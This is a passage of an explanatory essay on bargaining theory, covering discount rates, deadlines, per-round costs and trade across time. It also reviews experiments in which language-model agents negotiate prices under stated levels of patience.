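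A discount factor of 0.9 per round means little unless we know how long a round takes. It is clearer to give each agent a discount rate r per day and write its discount factor as δ = e^(−rτ), where τ is the time between offers in days. If a deal loses 10% of its value each day, r is about 0.105, and if it loses 60%, r is about 0.916.

Suppose the buyer has the lower rate and the seller the higher one. With daily offers, the prices are those in the middle row of the earlier table of discount factors. When offers are more frequent, who goes first matters less.

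| Time between offers | Price if the buyer's agent proposes first | Price if the seller's agent proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 43.75 | 49.38 |
| One hour | 46.07 | 46.31 |
| Approaching zero | 46.19 | 46.19 |

In the limit, agent 1's share is

r₂ / (r₁ + r₂).

An agent whose discount rate is half its opponent's gets two thirds of the surplus. Only the ratio matters, so rates of 1% and 2% a day lead to the same price as rates of 10% and 20%. This prediction is surprising for software that finishes bargaining within a minute, because a minute's delay costs both principals a negligible amount, yet the model makes the whole division depend on that cost.

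Very short rounds also greatly weaken the objection that an agent has no reason to wait its turn before countering an offer it has refused. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that the fixed timetable hardly constrains anyone when the interval between offers is that short.

The weighted version of Nash's solution that describes this limit maximises

u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂),

where each agent's utility is zero if the talks go on forever. With equal rates the weights are equal, and the price in the running example is 70 again. With rates of 1% for the buyer and 2% for the seller, the buyer's gain has twice the weight of the seller's, so the buyer gains 40, the seller gains 20 and the price is 60.

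Frequent offers can undermine the result when prices come in whole cents. Suppose that both agents lose 10% of a deal's value per day, exchange one offer per minute, and always propose 90 and refuse anything worse. If the buyer's agent offers 89.99, the seller's agent can refuse and get 90 a minute later. The delay costs it about 0.4 of a cent and the better price earns it a whole cent, so the refusal is credible. The same holds for every other price from 40 to 100, so the objectives no longer determine which one the agents choose.

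In 1989, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein described this problem for a dollar divided into cents and judged that it would seldom matter, because bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than they do discount factors. That seems right for people haggling but doubtful for software, because with these numbers the problem arises whenever rounds are shorter than about two minutes. A protocol could avoid it by allowing fractions of a cent or by slowing the agents down.

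### Delay or the risk of breakdown

A discount factor can also describe the risk that talks break down. In the games with such a risk that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied, the agents don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a probability q that the talks end for good. If q is 10%, waiting a round cuts the average value of a gain by a tenth, as a discount factor of 0.9 does. The formula for the shares stays the same, with 1 − q in place of both discount factors, provided that both agents get nothing if the talks break down. The price is again 68.42 if the buyer's agent proposes first.

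But in this version, a breakdown ends the talks for both sides, so neither agent can be more patient than the other. The limit is therefore Nash's ordinary solution, which weights the two agents equally. The utility functions also have to describe attitudes to risk, as in Nash's own theory, because the agents are now choosing between a certain deal and a gamble.

Most real talks involve both impatience and a risk of breakdown. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein combine the two by giving each agent the weight 1/(λ + r), where r is the agent's discount rate and λ is the rate at which talks break down. Suppose that the buyer's discount rate is 1% a day, the seller's is 3%, and neither gets anything if talks break down. With no risk of breakdown, the buyer gets three quarters of the surplus and the price is 55. If talks break down at a rate of 1% a day, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the buyer gets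 two thirds and the price is 60. At a breakdown rate of 9%, the price rises to about 67, because the difference in patience matters less when the shared risk is larger.

A principal who writes "treat each round of delay as a 10% loss" should explain what the loss represents. If the 10% is the chance that the other company's budget disappears, the other agent faces the same risk and the two bargain on equal terms. If it is the principal's own cost of going without the service, the other agent may have no such cost, which would leave the principal's agent in a weaker bargaining position.

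### Why a discount factor needs a utility curve

Suppose one buyer's utility is the square root of its gain, and its discount factor is 0.9. The utility of gaining g after t rounds of delay is

0.9ᵗ × √g.

Squaring this expression gives 0.81ᵗ × g. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so both formulas rank every pair of dated deals the same way. An agent with a square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.9 therefore makes the same choices in Rubinstein's model as one with a linear utility and a discount factor of 0.81.

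Benoît and Ok (2007), in *Delay aversion*, point out that when each party receives a single payment at one date, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences. Changing the discount factor from α to β only requires raising the original utility function u to the power ln β / ln α. For the change from 0.9 to 0.81, that power is ln 0.81 / ln 0.9 = 2, which is why squaring worked. They conclude that in bargaining of this kind, one cannot tell which of two agents dislikes delay more by comparing their discount factors.

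The price is still determinate, because it depends on how the agents rank dated deals, and the arbitrary part cancels out. Rubinstein started from such rankings and assumed that each player prefers more to less and sooner to later, that the comparison between two deals depends only on the time between them, and that a larger gain requires more compensation for delay.

Suppose the prompts give the square-root buyer and a linear seller the same discount factor, 0.9. The buyer then bargains as if its discount factor were 0.81. When it proposes first, it gets 0.1 / (1 − 0.81 × 0.9), or 36.9% of the surplus, and pays 77.86. When the seller proposes first, the price is 82.07. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, both prices approach 80.

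The square-root buyer also paid 80 under Nash's solution, because it feared losing the deal. That fear can't explain the same price in Rubinstein's model, where nothing is random. The economist Alvin Roth showed in 1985 that an agent's share in this game falls as its utility function becomes more curved, and he attributed this to risk aversion. Benoît and Ok argue that the cause is dislike of delay. A square-root buyer would give up 19% of its gain to settle one round earlier, while a linear buyer with the same discount factor would give up only 10%.

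A principal can avoid this confusion by stating a trade-off in money in the brief instead of a discount factor, such as "a gain of 30 next week is worth the same to us as a gain of 27 today". For the square-root buyer, the 27 would be 24.3. If the trade-off changes with the size of the deal, the brief needs several such comparisons. A programmer can derive a utility function and a discount factor from them, and a language model can use them directly.

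When payments arrive at several dates and each agent adds up their discounted utilities, the agent's preferences determine a single value for the discount factor δ. Even so, Benoît and Ok warn against comparing agents by this number alone. For example, two agents might each have 100 units to divide between now and the next period. The first has a linear utility and a discount factor of 0.9, so it uses everything now. The second has a square-root utility and a discount factor of only 0.5, yet it uses 80 now and saves 20, because the first few units in any period are very valuable to it.

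### A fixed cost for every round

Some costs of delay do not depend on the size of the deal. A lawyer charges by the hour, and a company that runs a language model may pay for every message the model generates. Rubinstein also solved this case, and the results are much more extreme.

Suppose each round costs the buyer 1 and the seller 2, and the agents do not otherwise mind waiting. When the seller's agent proposes, it can demand a price 1 worse for the buyer than waiting would be. When the buyer's agent proposes, it can demand a price 2 worse for the seller than waiting would be. Over each pair of rounds, the terms therefore shift by 1 in the buyer's favour. The talks have no fixed end, so this reasoning continues until the seller has nothing left to concede. If the buyer's agent proposes first, the price is 40 and the buyer takes the entire surplus. If the seller's agent proposes first,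 the price is 41, because the seller can keep only the 1 that the buyer saves by not waiting.

| Buyer's cost per round | Seller's cost per round | Price if the buyer's agent proposes first | Price if the seller's agent proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | Any price from 40 to 99 | Any price from 41 to 100 |

The size of the difference does not matter. Costs of 1.00 and 1.01 lead to the same lopsided division as costs of 1 and 2. If delay instead reduced the value of a deal by 1% per round for the buyer and 2% for the seller, the price would be about 60. In theory, then, writing "each round costs us 1" in a prompt leads to a very different price from writing "each round costs us 1%", even though the two phrases look almost interchangeable.

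When the agents' costs per round are equal, their objectives allow almost any price as an equilibrium, because at every price the gain from waiting for one's own turn equals the cost of waiting. If the cost per round is at most a third of the surplus, there are also some equilibria in which the agents refuse offers and pay for extra rounds, although each knows everything about the other. This delay can persist even when the time between offers becomes very short. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein use this case to question the common belief that fully informed, rational parties always reach an efficient deal when bargaining costs are low.

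The all-or-nothing prediction is hard to take literally when the costs are nearly equal. With costs of 1.00 and 1.01, the terms shift by only a cent every two rounds, so an agent must reason through thousands of rounds to see why it should give up the surplus. Both agents must also know which of them has the lower cost, and a small error about this would reverse the result. The prediction is more plausible when one side's costs are several times the other's.

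### Deadlines that both sides know

The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl studied alternating offers before Rubinstein did, using backward induction in games with a limited number of rounds. The two-round game with a price of 94 is an example, and the same calculation works for any number of rounds. If the first proposer gets a share x in a game with n rounds, the first proposer in a game with n + 1 rounds has to offer its opponent δx and can keep 1 − δx.

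With discount factors of 0.9 and the buyer's agent proposing first, the prices are as follows.

| Number of rounds | Who makes the last proposal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer's agent | 40.00 |
| 2 | Seller's agent | 94.00 |
| 3 | Buyer's agent | 45.40 |
| 10 | Seller's agent | 79.43 |
| 11 | Buyer's agent | 58.51 |
| 50 | Seller's agent | 68.58 |
| 51 | Buyer's agent | 68.27 |
| No limit | Nobody | 68.42 |

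As in the two-round game, the agent that makes the last proposal has the advantage. A distant deadline matters less, because agents heavily discount the threat of a final offer far in the future. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe Binmore's general result that if the game without a deadline has only one equilibrium outcome, the outcomes with a deadline approach it as the deadline moves further away.

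Software agents may reach a limit of 50 rounds quickly. Faster offers remove the advantage of proposing first, but not the advantage of proposing last. If both sides lose a tenth of the value each day and offers follow each other almost instantly, the last proposer gets a share of about (1 + 0.9ᵀ)/2, where T is the number of days until the deadline. With one day left, that is 95% of the surplus, so the price is 97 or 43 depending on which side proposes last. With 30 days left, it is 52%, and the price is about 71 or 69. If the protocol allows only ten turns and they take a few seconds in total, the last proposer gets almost the whole surplus.

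This matters for protocols with a fixed last turn, such as Albayaydh and Zhao's. Whether the number of turns is even or odd can affect the price more than anything in the two objectives. A designer who wants the objectives to matter could choose at random who speaks last, or end the talks with a small probability after each refusal. The second method replaces the deadline with the breakdown risk that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky analysed.

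The figures assume that both agents know the deadline and reason correctly backward from the last round. In the ten-round game, the buyer's agent pays 79.43 at the start because of what would happen if the first nine offers were refused. If it doubts that the seller's agent has made the same calculation, it may reasonably open with a lower offer.

### Trading early units for late ones

So far, patience has affected only how the agents divide a fixed surplus. When a deal covers several dates, differences in patience also create something to trade.

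Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of computing time now and another 100 units a year from now. Each unit gives its user a utility of 1 when it arrives. Agent A's yearly discount factor is 0.9 and agent B's is 0.5. If they split the units equally at both dates, A's total discounted utility is 50 + 0.9 × 50 = 95 and B's is 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.

A later unit is worth 0.9 early units to A and 0.5 to B, so both gain if B trades later units to A for between 0.5 and 0.9 early units each. Suppose B trades all 50 of its later units to A for 35 early units, a rate of 0.7.

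| Division | A's units now and later | B's units now and later | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split at each date | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 95 | 75 |
| A takes all later units and 5 early ones | 5 and 100 | 95 and 0 | 95 | 95 |
| A takes all later units and 15 early ones | 15 and 100 | 85 and 0 | 105 | 85 |
| A takes all later units and 25 early ones | 25 and 100 | 75 and 0 | 115 | 75 |

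Both agents do better than under the equal split if A takes all the later units and between 5 and 25 of the early ones. The discount factors make this trade possible, but where in that range the agents end up depends again on what happens without a deal. If they would otherwise split each date's units equally, Nash's solution gives A 15 early units. If they would otherwise get nothing, it gives A only 5, and each agent's discounted total is 95.

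The trade has the same form as exchanging earlier delivery for a higher price, with dates in place of issues. Two agents that bargain over each date separately will miss this trade, and so will an agent instructed only to get at least half of the units every year. B gets no later units because the utilities are linear. If both agents had square-root utilities and divided the early units equally, the efficient division of the later units would give A about 76 and B about 24.

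*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) studies this kind of trade between two players who play the same game repeatedly without a binding contract. When both players have the same discount factor, they can get any average payoffs that taking turns would produce by randomising among the outcomes of a single round instead. When their discount factors differ, they can trade payoffs across time, which typically widens the range of possible payoffs. Fujishige and Chen (2013) add that this range generally keeps expanding as the game gets longer. In the computing example, a third year with another 100 units would raise the total gain over equal splitting from 20 to 48, measured in early units.

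But Lehrer and Pauzner also found that many of these trades cannot be sustained in equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are, even when each player would get more over the whole game than it could secure alone. When discount factors are identical, sufficiently patient players can sustain all such payoffs. The computing example suggests why trade across time is harder. After the first year, B has used its 85 early units and has nothing more to gain. If no contract stops it, B will claim a share of the later units, and A, expecting this, will not give up the early ones. In a longer relationship, the agents could leave B a few units every year so that it always has something to lose, although this uses up part of the gain.

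Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, looked for such trades in laboratory games where players repeatedly had to coordinate on who would get the higher payoff. When the discount factors were far apart, players often traded across time, with the impatient player getting the higher payoff for an initial phase and the patient player getting it afterwards. Even a small difference in discount factors significantly reduced coordination failures, apparently because it gave the players an obvious rule for who should go first. The players did not bargain over an exchange rate, so the results don't show how much the patient player would have given up for the later payoffs.

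## What AI agents do with a stated level of patience

The concession strategies that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998 build patience into an agent through a curve, a formula that turns the time left before a deadline into the agent's next offer. For a buyer's agent, the price offered at time t is

p(t) = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^(1/β),

where T is the deadline and β is a number that the programmer chooses. Whatever β is, the agent reaches its limit exactly at the deadline. With β = 1 it raises its offer at a steady pace. With β below 1 it barely moves until the deadline is close, and with β above 1 it makes most of its concessions early. A seller's agent uses the same formula to come down from a high opening price.

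In the running example, suppose the buyer's agent opens at 40 and rises steadily towards its limit of 100, while the seller's agent opens at 100 and falls towards 40. They share a deadline and settle when their offers meet.

| Seller's β | Share of the time used before the offers meet | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 85.29 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 77.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 70.00 |
| 2 | 38% | 62.92 |
| 5 | 25% | 54.71 |

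If both agents have the same β, the price is 70 again, and β affects only how long they take to agree. Two agents with β = 0.2 use 87% of the available time, while two with β = 5 use 3%. A shorter deadline has a similar effect to a higher β. If both agents concede steadily but the buyer's agent has half as much time as the seller's, the buyer's agent concedes twice as fast and the price is 80.

In the alternating-offers model, a patient agent gets more because its opponent knows that the agent loses little by waiting. With a concession curve, the opponent doesn't need to know this. The buyer's agent in the table never learns the seller's β, and it pays more to a stubborn seller only because its own formula keeps raising its offer.

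The curve also need not reflect how much the principal actually loses from delay. Suppose the deadline is ten rounds away and each round reduces the value of the seller's gain by 10%. Lowering the seller's β from 1 to 0.2 raises its gain from 30 to about 45 but postpones the deal from round 5 to between rounds 7 and 8. After discounting, the gain still rises, from 17.7 to 20.4. If each round instead reduces the value by 20%, the discounted gain falls from 9.8 to 8.4. The best β therefore depends on the principal's actual loss from delay and on how the other agent concedes.

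### Patience in words

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), an early test with language models, described patience in words and then inferred a numerical value for it. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over the price of one item, with the seller always making the first offer. In one version, the prompt told each agent to be patient. In another, it said the agent was busy and told it to close quickly, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price" in the seller's case. Both agents knew the seller's cost, which was always $1,000, and the buyer's value, which ranged from $1,000 to $2,900.

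If two agents have the same discount factor δ, Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer a share of 1/(1 + δ). Deng and colleagues measured the seller's average share for buyer values of at least $2,000, where it was fairly stable, and used the formula to solve for δ.

| Instruction to both agents | Seller's share of the surplus | Implied discount factor | Equivalent price in the running example |
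|---|---|---|---|
| Close quickly | 78% | 0.28 | 87 |
| Be patient | 63% | 0.59 | 78 |

The estimates change in the expected direction, but they are hard to accept as measurements of patience. A discount factor of 0.59 means that an agent told to be patient would give up 41% of a deal's value to avoid one more round. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the seller's whole advantage comes from moving first. Because the seller always moved first, some or all of that advantage could instead come from a tendency of the model to favour sellers. The instruction to hurry also gave the agents permission to accept worse prices, which is separate from how much a delay reduces a deal's value to them.

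Another of their results suggests that the 0.28 describes one combination of model, instructions and information, rather than a stable trait of the model. When both agents were in a hurry but only the buyer knew both the cost and the value, the seller's advantage disappeared and the average price was about halfway between the cost and the value. Rubinstein's formula doesn't apply to that case because the seller lacked information, but the same words about patience still led to very different prices. The two agents also always had the same level of patience, whereas the theory's main prediction is about what happens when one is more patient than the other.

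### Nine models with disclosed discount factors

Liang and Xu tested unequal patience directly. A seller and a buyer negotiated the size of an order and its total price. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The buyer knew whether demand was strong, averaging 80 units, or weak, averaging 40, but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The most profitable order equals average demand and creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is strong and $960 when it is weak.

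The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Their prompts gave both discount factors but no advice on what to offer. The main experiment consisted of 2,160 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves. Pairings of different models and variations on the design brought the total to 9,840.

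The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfect equilibrium to games with private information. Each party's plan must be optimal given its beliefs, which it must update sensibly from the offers it sees. Feng, Lai and Lu derived this equilibrium in 2015 for talks the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived a counterpart for talks the buyer opens. If the buyer proposes first, it reveals its demand through the quantity it asks for, and the two settle in round one. If the seller proposes first, a buyer with strong demand accepts at once, while a buyer with weak demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Talks last 1.25 rounds on average.

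The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and, before discounting, earned 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and discounting for the delay reduced that share to 66.2%, a loss of almost a third.

More capable models weren't faster. The companies' flagship models took 3.25 rounds and the weakest tier took 2.75. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max earned 98.7% of the possible surplus before discounting, but it took 3.75 rounds and kept only 50.8% after discounting, the lowest of the nine models. Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash settled in 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%, the highest.

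Some of the delay came from the sellers' opening offers. These averaged about 60 units, halfway between the quantities that suit strong and weak demand, so they were wrong for both kinds of buyer. Buyers' opening offers were much closer to the right quantities, at about 78 units for strong demand and 42 for weak, but the talks they opened were just as slow. Most of the remaining bargaining in those talks was over price.

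Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. Flagship models never broke the rule against loss-making contracts, while middle-tier models broke it in 0.6% of agreements and the weakest tier in 19.2%. Almost all the violations came from GPT-4o-mini (a 36.2% violation rate) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models in the study that do not reason before answering. In one case, a buyer's agent offered $2,400 for 40 units that it could expect to resell for $2,160.63, and wrote in its private notes that the deal left a small profit. Buyers made such mistakes more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to multiply its unit cost by the quantity, while a buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand.

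### A strong effect, pulled towards equality

In the main experiment, Liang and Xu used four pairs of discount factors. The loss from delay in the table is the difference between the surplus before and after discounting, as a percentage of the largest possible surplus.

| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Average rounds | Loss from delay | Buyer's share | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
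| 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.39 | 21% | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 3.09 | 32% | 51.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 2.63 | 34% | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 2.82 | 30% | 70.9% | 91.4% |

The agents finished bargaining sooner when delay reduced the value of a deal more, but not nearly soon enough. A party with a discount factor of 0.4 loses 60% of its remaining value with each extra round, yet the talks still took more than two and a half rounds.

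Large differences in patience also shifted the division in the direction that theory predicts. The buyer's average share rose from 40% when it was much less patient than the seller to 71% when it was much more patient, compared with 13% and 91% in equilibrium. In the running example, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would pay about 76, whereas the alternating-offers model gives a price of 91 or 96, depending on who proposes first. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller would pay about 57 instead of 44 or 49. For all nine models, the division was closer to an even split than in equilibrium.

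A moderate difference in patience hardly changed the buyer's share, which should have halved when its discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7. The models seem to follow a rough rule that a much more patient party deserves better terms, rather than a smooth formula. The experiment tested only four pairs of discount factors, so it can't show how large the difference in patience must be before such a rule would apply.

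In Liang and Xu's experiment, stated patience, set by the discount factors, accounts for 13.8% of the total variation in the buyer's share. Patience and the other three factors they compared (the buyer's demand, who proposed first and the model's capability tier) together account for 15.4%. Liang and Xu therefore report that patience explains 90% of the variation that their design produces. Most of the total variation comes from other sources, including random differences between repeated runs of the same negotiation.

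The 90% also doesn't account for which company made the model, because that was not one of the four factors. Average buyer shares ranged from 38% to 91% across the nine models, compared with 40% to 71% across the four patience settings. Without Qwen3-Max, the models' averages range from 38% to 67% and vary less than the averages for the patience settings. In this experiment, stated patience has the strongest influence on the division once a principal has chosen a model, but the choice of model may matter as much.

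### What each model brought to the table

The average buyer's share ranged by provider from 40% for OpenAI to 70% for Alibaba. Each model bargained with itself, so these averages reflect both how it buys and how it sells. Liang and Xu separated the two by pairing the three flagship models with each other in both roles.

| Model | Buyer's share when it bargains with itself | Its own share as buyer against the other two | Its own share as seller against the other two |
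|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max seemed to be a strong buyer only because it was bargaining with a copy of itself, which was a very accommodating seller. Against the other two models, it did worse than Gemini-3-Pro in both roles. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus. When it bargained with a copy of itself, both sides did this and ended up dividing the surplus nearly evenly, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max made softer counteroffers. GPT-5.2's private notes often mentioned fair splits and covering costs, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a margin to its costs and wait.

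Swapping the buyer and seller within these pairs changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Even here, changing which side was patient had a larger effect. The buyer's share was 81% when the buyer was patient and 46% when the seller was.

When two models from the same company bargained, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus as the buyer against GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer against GPT-5-mini. As a seller, GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini and earned an average of $931, compared with $680. These profits are before discounting, so they don't reflect the loss from taking longer.

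The differences between providers do not depend on persuasion. Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment with numerical offers and no written messages, and the ranking of the three companies stayed the same, though some individual models changed. GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 42% to 51%, while the middle and top Google models shifted towards sellers.

### Taking the discount factor out of the prompt

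Companies that deploy negotiating agents rarely give them a formula for discounting, so Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with prompts that did not mention patience or time pressure. They compared these with negotiations in which both discount factors were 0.9. The agents took longer without discounting, 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and found equally efficient contracts. Alibaba's models still favoured buyers the most and OpenAI's the least, and weaker models still accepted more loss-making deals.

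They conclude that the language of discounting is a cue about tempo and does not drive the main results. That seems right for efficiency and the differences between companies. But the comparison can't show whether patience affects how the surplus is divided, because two equally patient agents should split it about evenly anyway. There would be an advantage to remove only if the pair started with unequal discount factors. The finding is therefore compatible with the large shifts in share when one side had a discount factor of 0.4.

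Agents have some tendency to settle early even when their brief does not mention patience. Without discounting, nothing in the prompt made an early agreement better than a late one, but the agents still settled long before the ten-round limit.

### Stated patience and the real cost of delay

Language models exchange offers so fast that a principal loses almost nothing from the time each round takes. Its losses come from slower processes, such as waiting for a manager's approval or running short of stock. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish the principal's real discount factor from prompted patience, which is the discount factor written into an agent's instructions. The principal can set prompted patience freely, even though it can't choose its real discount factor.

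To test whether a principal benefits from giving its agent a discount factor different from its own, the researchers set one side's prompted discount factor to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then valued the resulting deals at the principal's real discount factor and identified which setting gave each model the highest average payoff.

| Principal's real discount factor | Side | Models for which the real value was the best one to state | What worked best for the others |
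|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 of 9 | Less patience than the real value for 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 of 9 | – |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 of 9 | More patience for 3, less for 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 of 9 | More patience for 7 |

The results for sellers are close to what the alternating-offers model suggests, which is that an agent gets better terms when both sides believe it can wait. The highest value a seller could state was 0.9, so for a seller whose real value was 0.9, stating the truth and stating the highest value were the same. When the real value was 0.7, most seller models did better by stating 0.9. The experiment does not show whether 0.95 or 0.99 would have been better still.

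Buyers often did better by understating their patience, which theory does not predict. The main results point to a likely reason. Lowering the buyer's stated discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 left its average share at 51%, but shortened the talks by 0.3 rounds and cut the failure rate from 2.0% to 0.6%. The buyer saved time without losing share because the models did not respond to this difference as theory predicts. At 0.4, the buyer's share did fall. The effect also depended on who proposed first. Both kinds of buyer did best by stating 0.7 when the seller proposed first, but a buyer with weak demand did best by stating its true value of 0.9 when it made the first proposal itself.

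The best value to state also varied widely between models. When the true discount factor was 0.9, a principal buying through GPT-4o-mini gained $278 on average by stating 0.7, and one using GPT-5-mini gained $234, while one using GPT-5.2 did best by stating the true value. The two gains are substantial relative to the average surplus in these negotiations, which was about $1,560.

The averages across all models need more caution. For each combination of model, demand and first proposer, Liang and Xu took the highest payoff among the three settings and subtracted the payoff earned by stating the real value. They report average gains of $75 for buyers and $18 for sellers when the real value is 0.9, and $41 for buyers and $67 for sellers when it is 0.7. This measure can't be negative, because stating the real value is one of the three settings. With only 15 runs per setting in each combination,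 the best setting would often beat the truthful one by chance even if patience had no effect. A separate statistical test did find that payoffs differ between settings by more than chance would explain, so prompted patience does matter. But a principal who picked a setting this way should expect a smaller gain in new negotiations.

Both prompts included the altered number. When a buyer with a real discount factor of 0.9 stated 0.7, the seller's agent also read 0.7. The experiment therefore tested a public announcement that the other side accepted as true, as much as a private instruction to one's own agent. It also kept the other principal's choice fixed, whereas a real counterparty could respond by changing its own agent's patience.

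### A test with a known last round

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants at the University of Osaka bargain over how to divide 100 points, either with GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, or with each other, in at most three rounds. The player who proposed in rounds one and three had a discount factor of 0.6, and the other player had one of 0.4.

Backward induction predicts an opening offer of 16 points. The first player can claim all 100 points in round three, so the second player has to offer 60 in round two and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player in round one.

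GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 in 253 of 260 games. People opened with an average offer of 42 to each other and 38 to the model, and almost nobody offered 16.

The number 40 may come from a preference for a 60–40 split. It is also what an agent would offer if it looked only one round ahead and assumed that the other player would then take everything, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. The model's counteroffers also fit this second explanation. When it refused a person's opening offer, it proposed giving that person 58 or 59 points on average, close to the 60 it would offer in round two by the same reasoning. That left the model with about 42 points, worth only 17 after discounting. In 40 of the 41 games in which it refused, the model proposed a deal worth less to it than the one it had turned down. People who refused an offer usually did the same.

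Fu and colleagues used only one pair of discount factors, so their results can't show how the model responds when delay reduces payoffs by more or less. Trying several pairs would distinguish the two explanations. If the second player's discount factor rose to 0.7, an agent that looks one round ahead would offer 70, while one that tends toward 60–40 splits would still offer 40.

The language models' weak response to patience has some precedent in experiments with people. In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth found that people's bargaining did not closely match equilibrium predictions. In a 2024 experiment by Heggedal and McKay, changing people's discount factors had only small and mixed effects. Models trained largely on human writing may have picked up human habits of fair division, although none of these experiments tests that directly.

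### Theory from memory, the round limit and hidden patience

Game theory textbooks explain Rubinstein's model, so the language models' training data very probably included it. Liang and Xu's prompts resemble such a textbook, with the standard symbols, the formula for discounted utility and a statement that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder. A model could recognise the setting and reproduce the result that patient parties do better, without working out what patience is worth in this negotiation.

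The results fit that description fairly well. If the models had recalled and applied the full formula, the shares would have been more extreme and most talks would have ended in the first or second round. The models reproduced the well-known conclusion but not the size of the effect, and they also missed a less well-known prediction. In the equilibrium, an impatient buyer with strong demand has more reason than a patient one to pretend that its demand is weak. Liang and Xu used another language model to classify the buyers' messages and private reasoning, and found the opposite. Buyers with strong demand pretended in 18% of their turns when both sides were patient and in 9% when the buyer was very impatient.

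Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made talks shorter but did not significantly change the buyer's share. This suggests that too little calculation is not the main reason deals tended towards an equal split, though averaging over all four patience settings could hide changes in opposite directions. A better test would describe the loss from delay without the textbook language, for example as fruit that spoils at a given rate, and check whether the price changes in the same way.

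The ten-round limit may also have influenced the results, because Liang and Xu told the agents about it and never varied it. In theory, such a limit matters when both discount factors are 0.9 but makes almost no difference when one side's is 0.4.

| | Buyer's share if it proposes first | Buyer's share if the seller proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information theory without a limit | 47% | 39% |
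| Full-information theory with ten rounds | 42% | 46% |
| Liang and Xu's agents | 54% | 53% |

These are averages over the four patience settings. The models' shares match neither version of the theory, and who proposed first hardly mattered, even though the agents were told in the prompt that proposers get more. The agents do not seem to have reasoned backward from round ten. The ten-round limit could still have affected them by making the talks seem short, but only an experiment with several limits would show whether it did. Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining test can't separate the effect of a deadline from that of patience either, because the agents in it lose nothing by delaying.

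The effect of disclosed patience is the hardest result to apply to real negotiations, because a firm seldom tells its supplier how urgently it needs a deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, an impatient buyer could get a worse deal because its own agent conceded sooner or because the seller's agent, which was also given the buyer's discount factor, demanded more. If only the buyer's agent is given the discount factor, the second effect disappears unless the seller's agent infers the buyer's impatience from behaviour such as large early concessions.

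The older concession curves work only through the agent's own concessions, so stated patience could still affect the price when the other side doesn't know about it. How much of the shift from 40% to 71% would remain is unknown, but an experiment could measure it by giving each agent only its own discount factor and leaving the rest of the prompts unchanged.

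## When the objectives allow more than one outcome

The language models' deals could be judged too equal only because theory predicts a single division for two agents with known discount factors. Such an outcome is determinate, meaning it is the only one that the objectives and the rules of the game allow. Many negotiations have no determinate outcome. Sometimes an objective doesn't rank all the possible deals, which is a separate problem. But even when every agent can rank every deal and knows the others' rankings, the game may have many equilibria. The terms then depend on which equilibrium the agents expect each other to play.

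### Three agents, each with a veto

Suppose the seller needs data owned by a third company to provide the service. The buyer's, seller's and owner's agents must all agree on how to divide the surplus of 60. They take turns proposing in that order, then start again. The agent due to propose next responds first, followed by the remaining agent. If either refuses, the next agent makes a new proposal one round later. All three have a discount factor of 0.9.

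In one equilibrium, the agents ignore earlier rounds, and whoever proposes keeps the same amount x. The agent next in line could refuse and keep x a round later, so it accepts 0.9x. The last agent could refuse and get 0.9x a round later as the next in line, so it accepts 0.81x. The three amounts add up to 60, so x = 60 / (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 22.14. The buyer's agent gets 22.14, the seller's agent 19.93 and the owner's agent 17.93, or about 37%, 33% and 30%.

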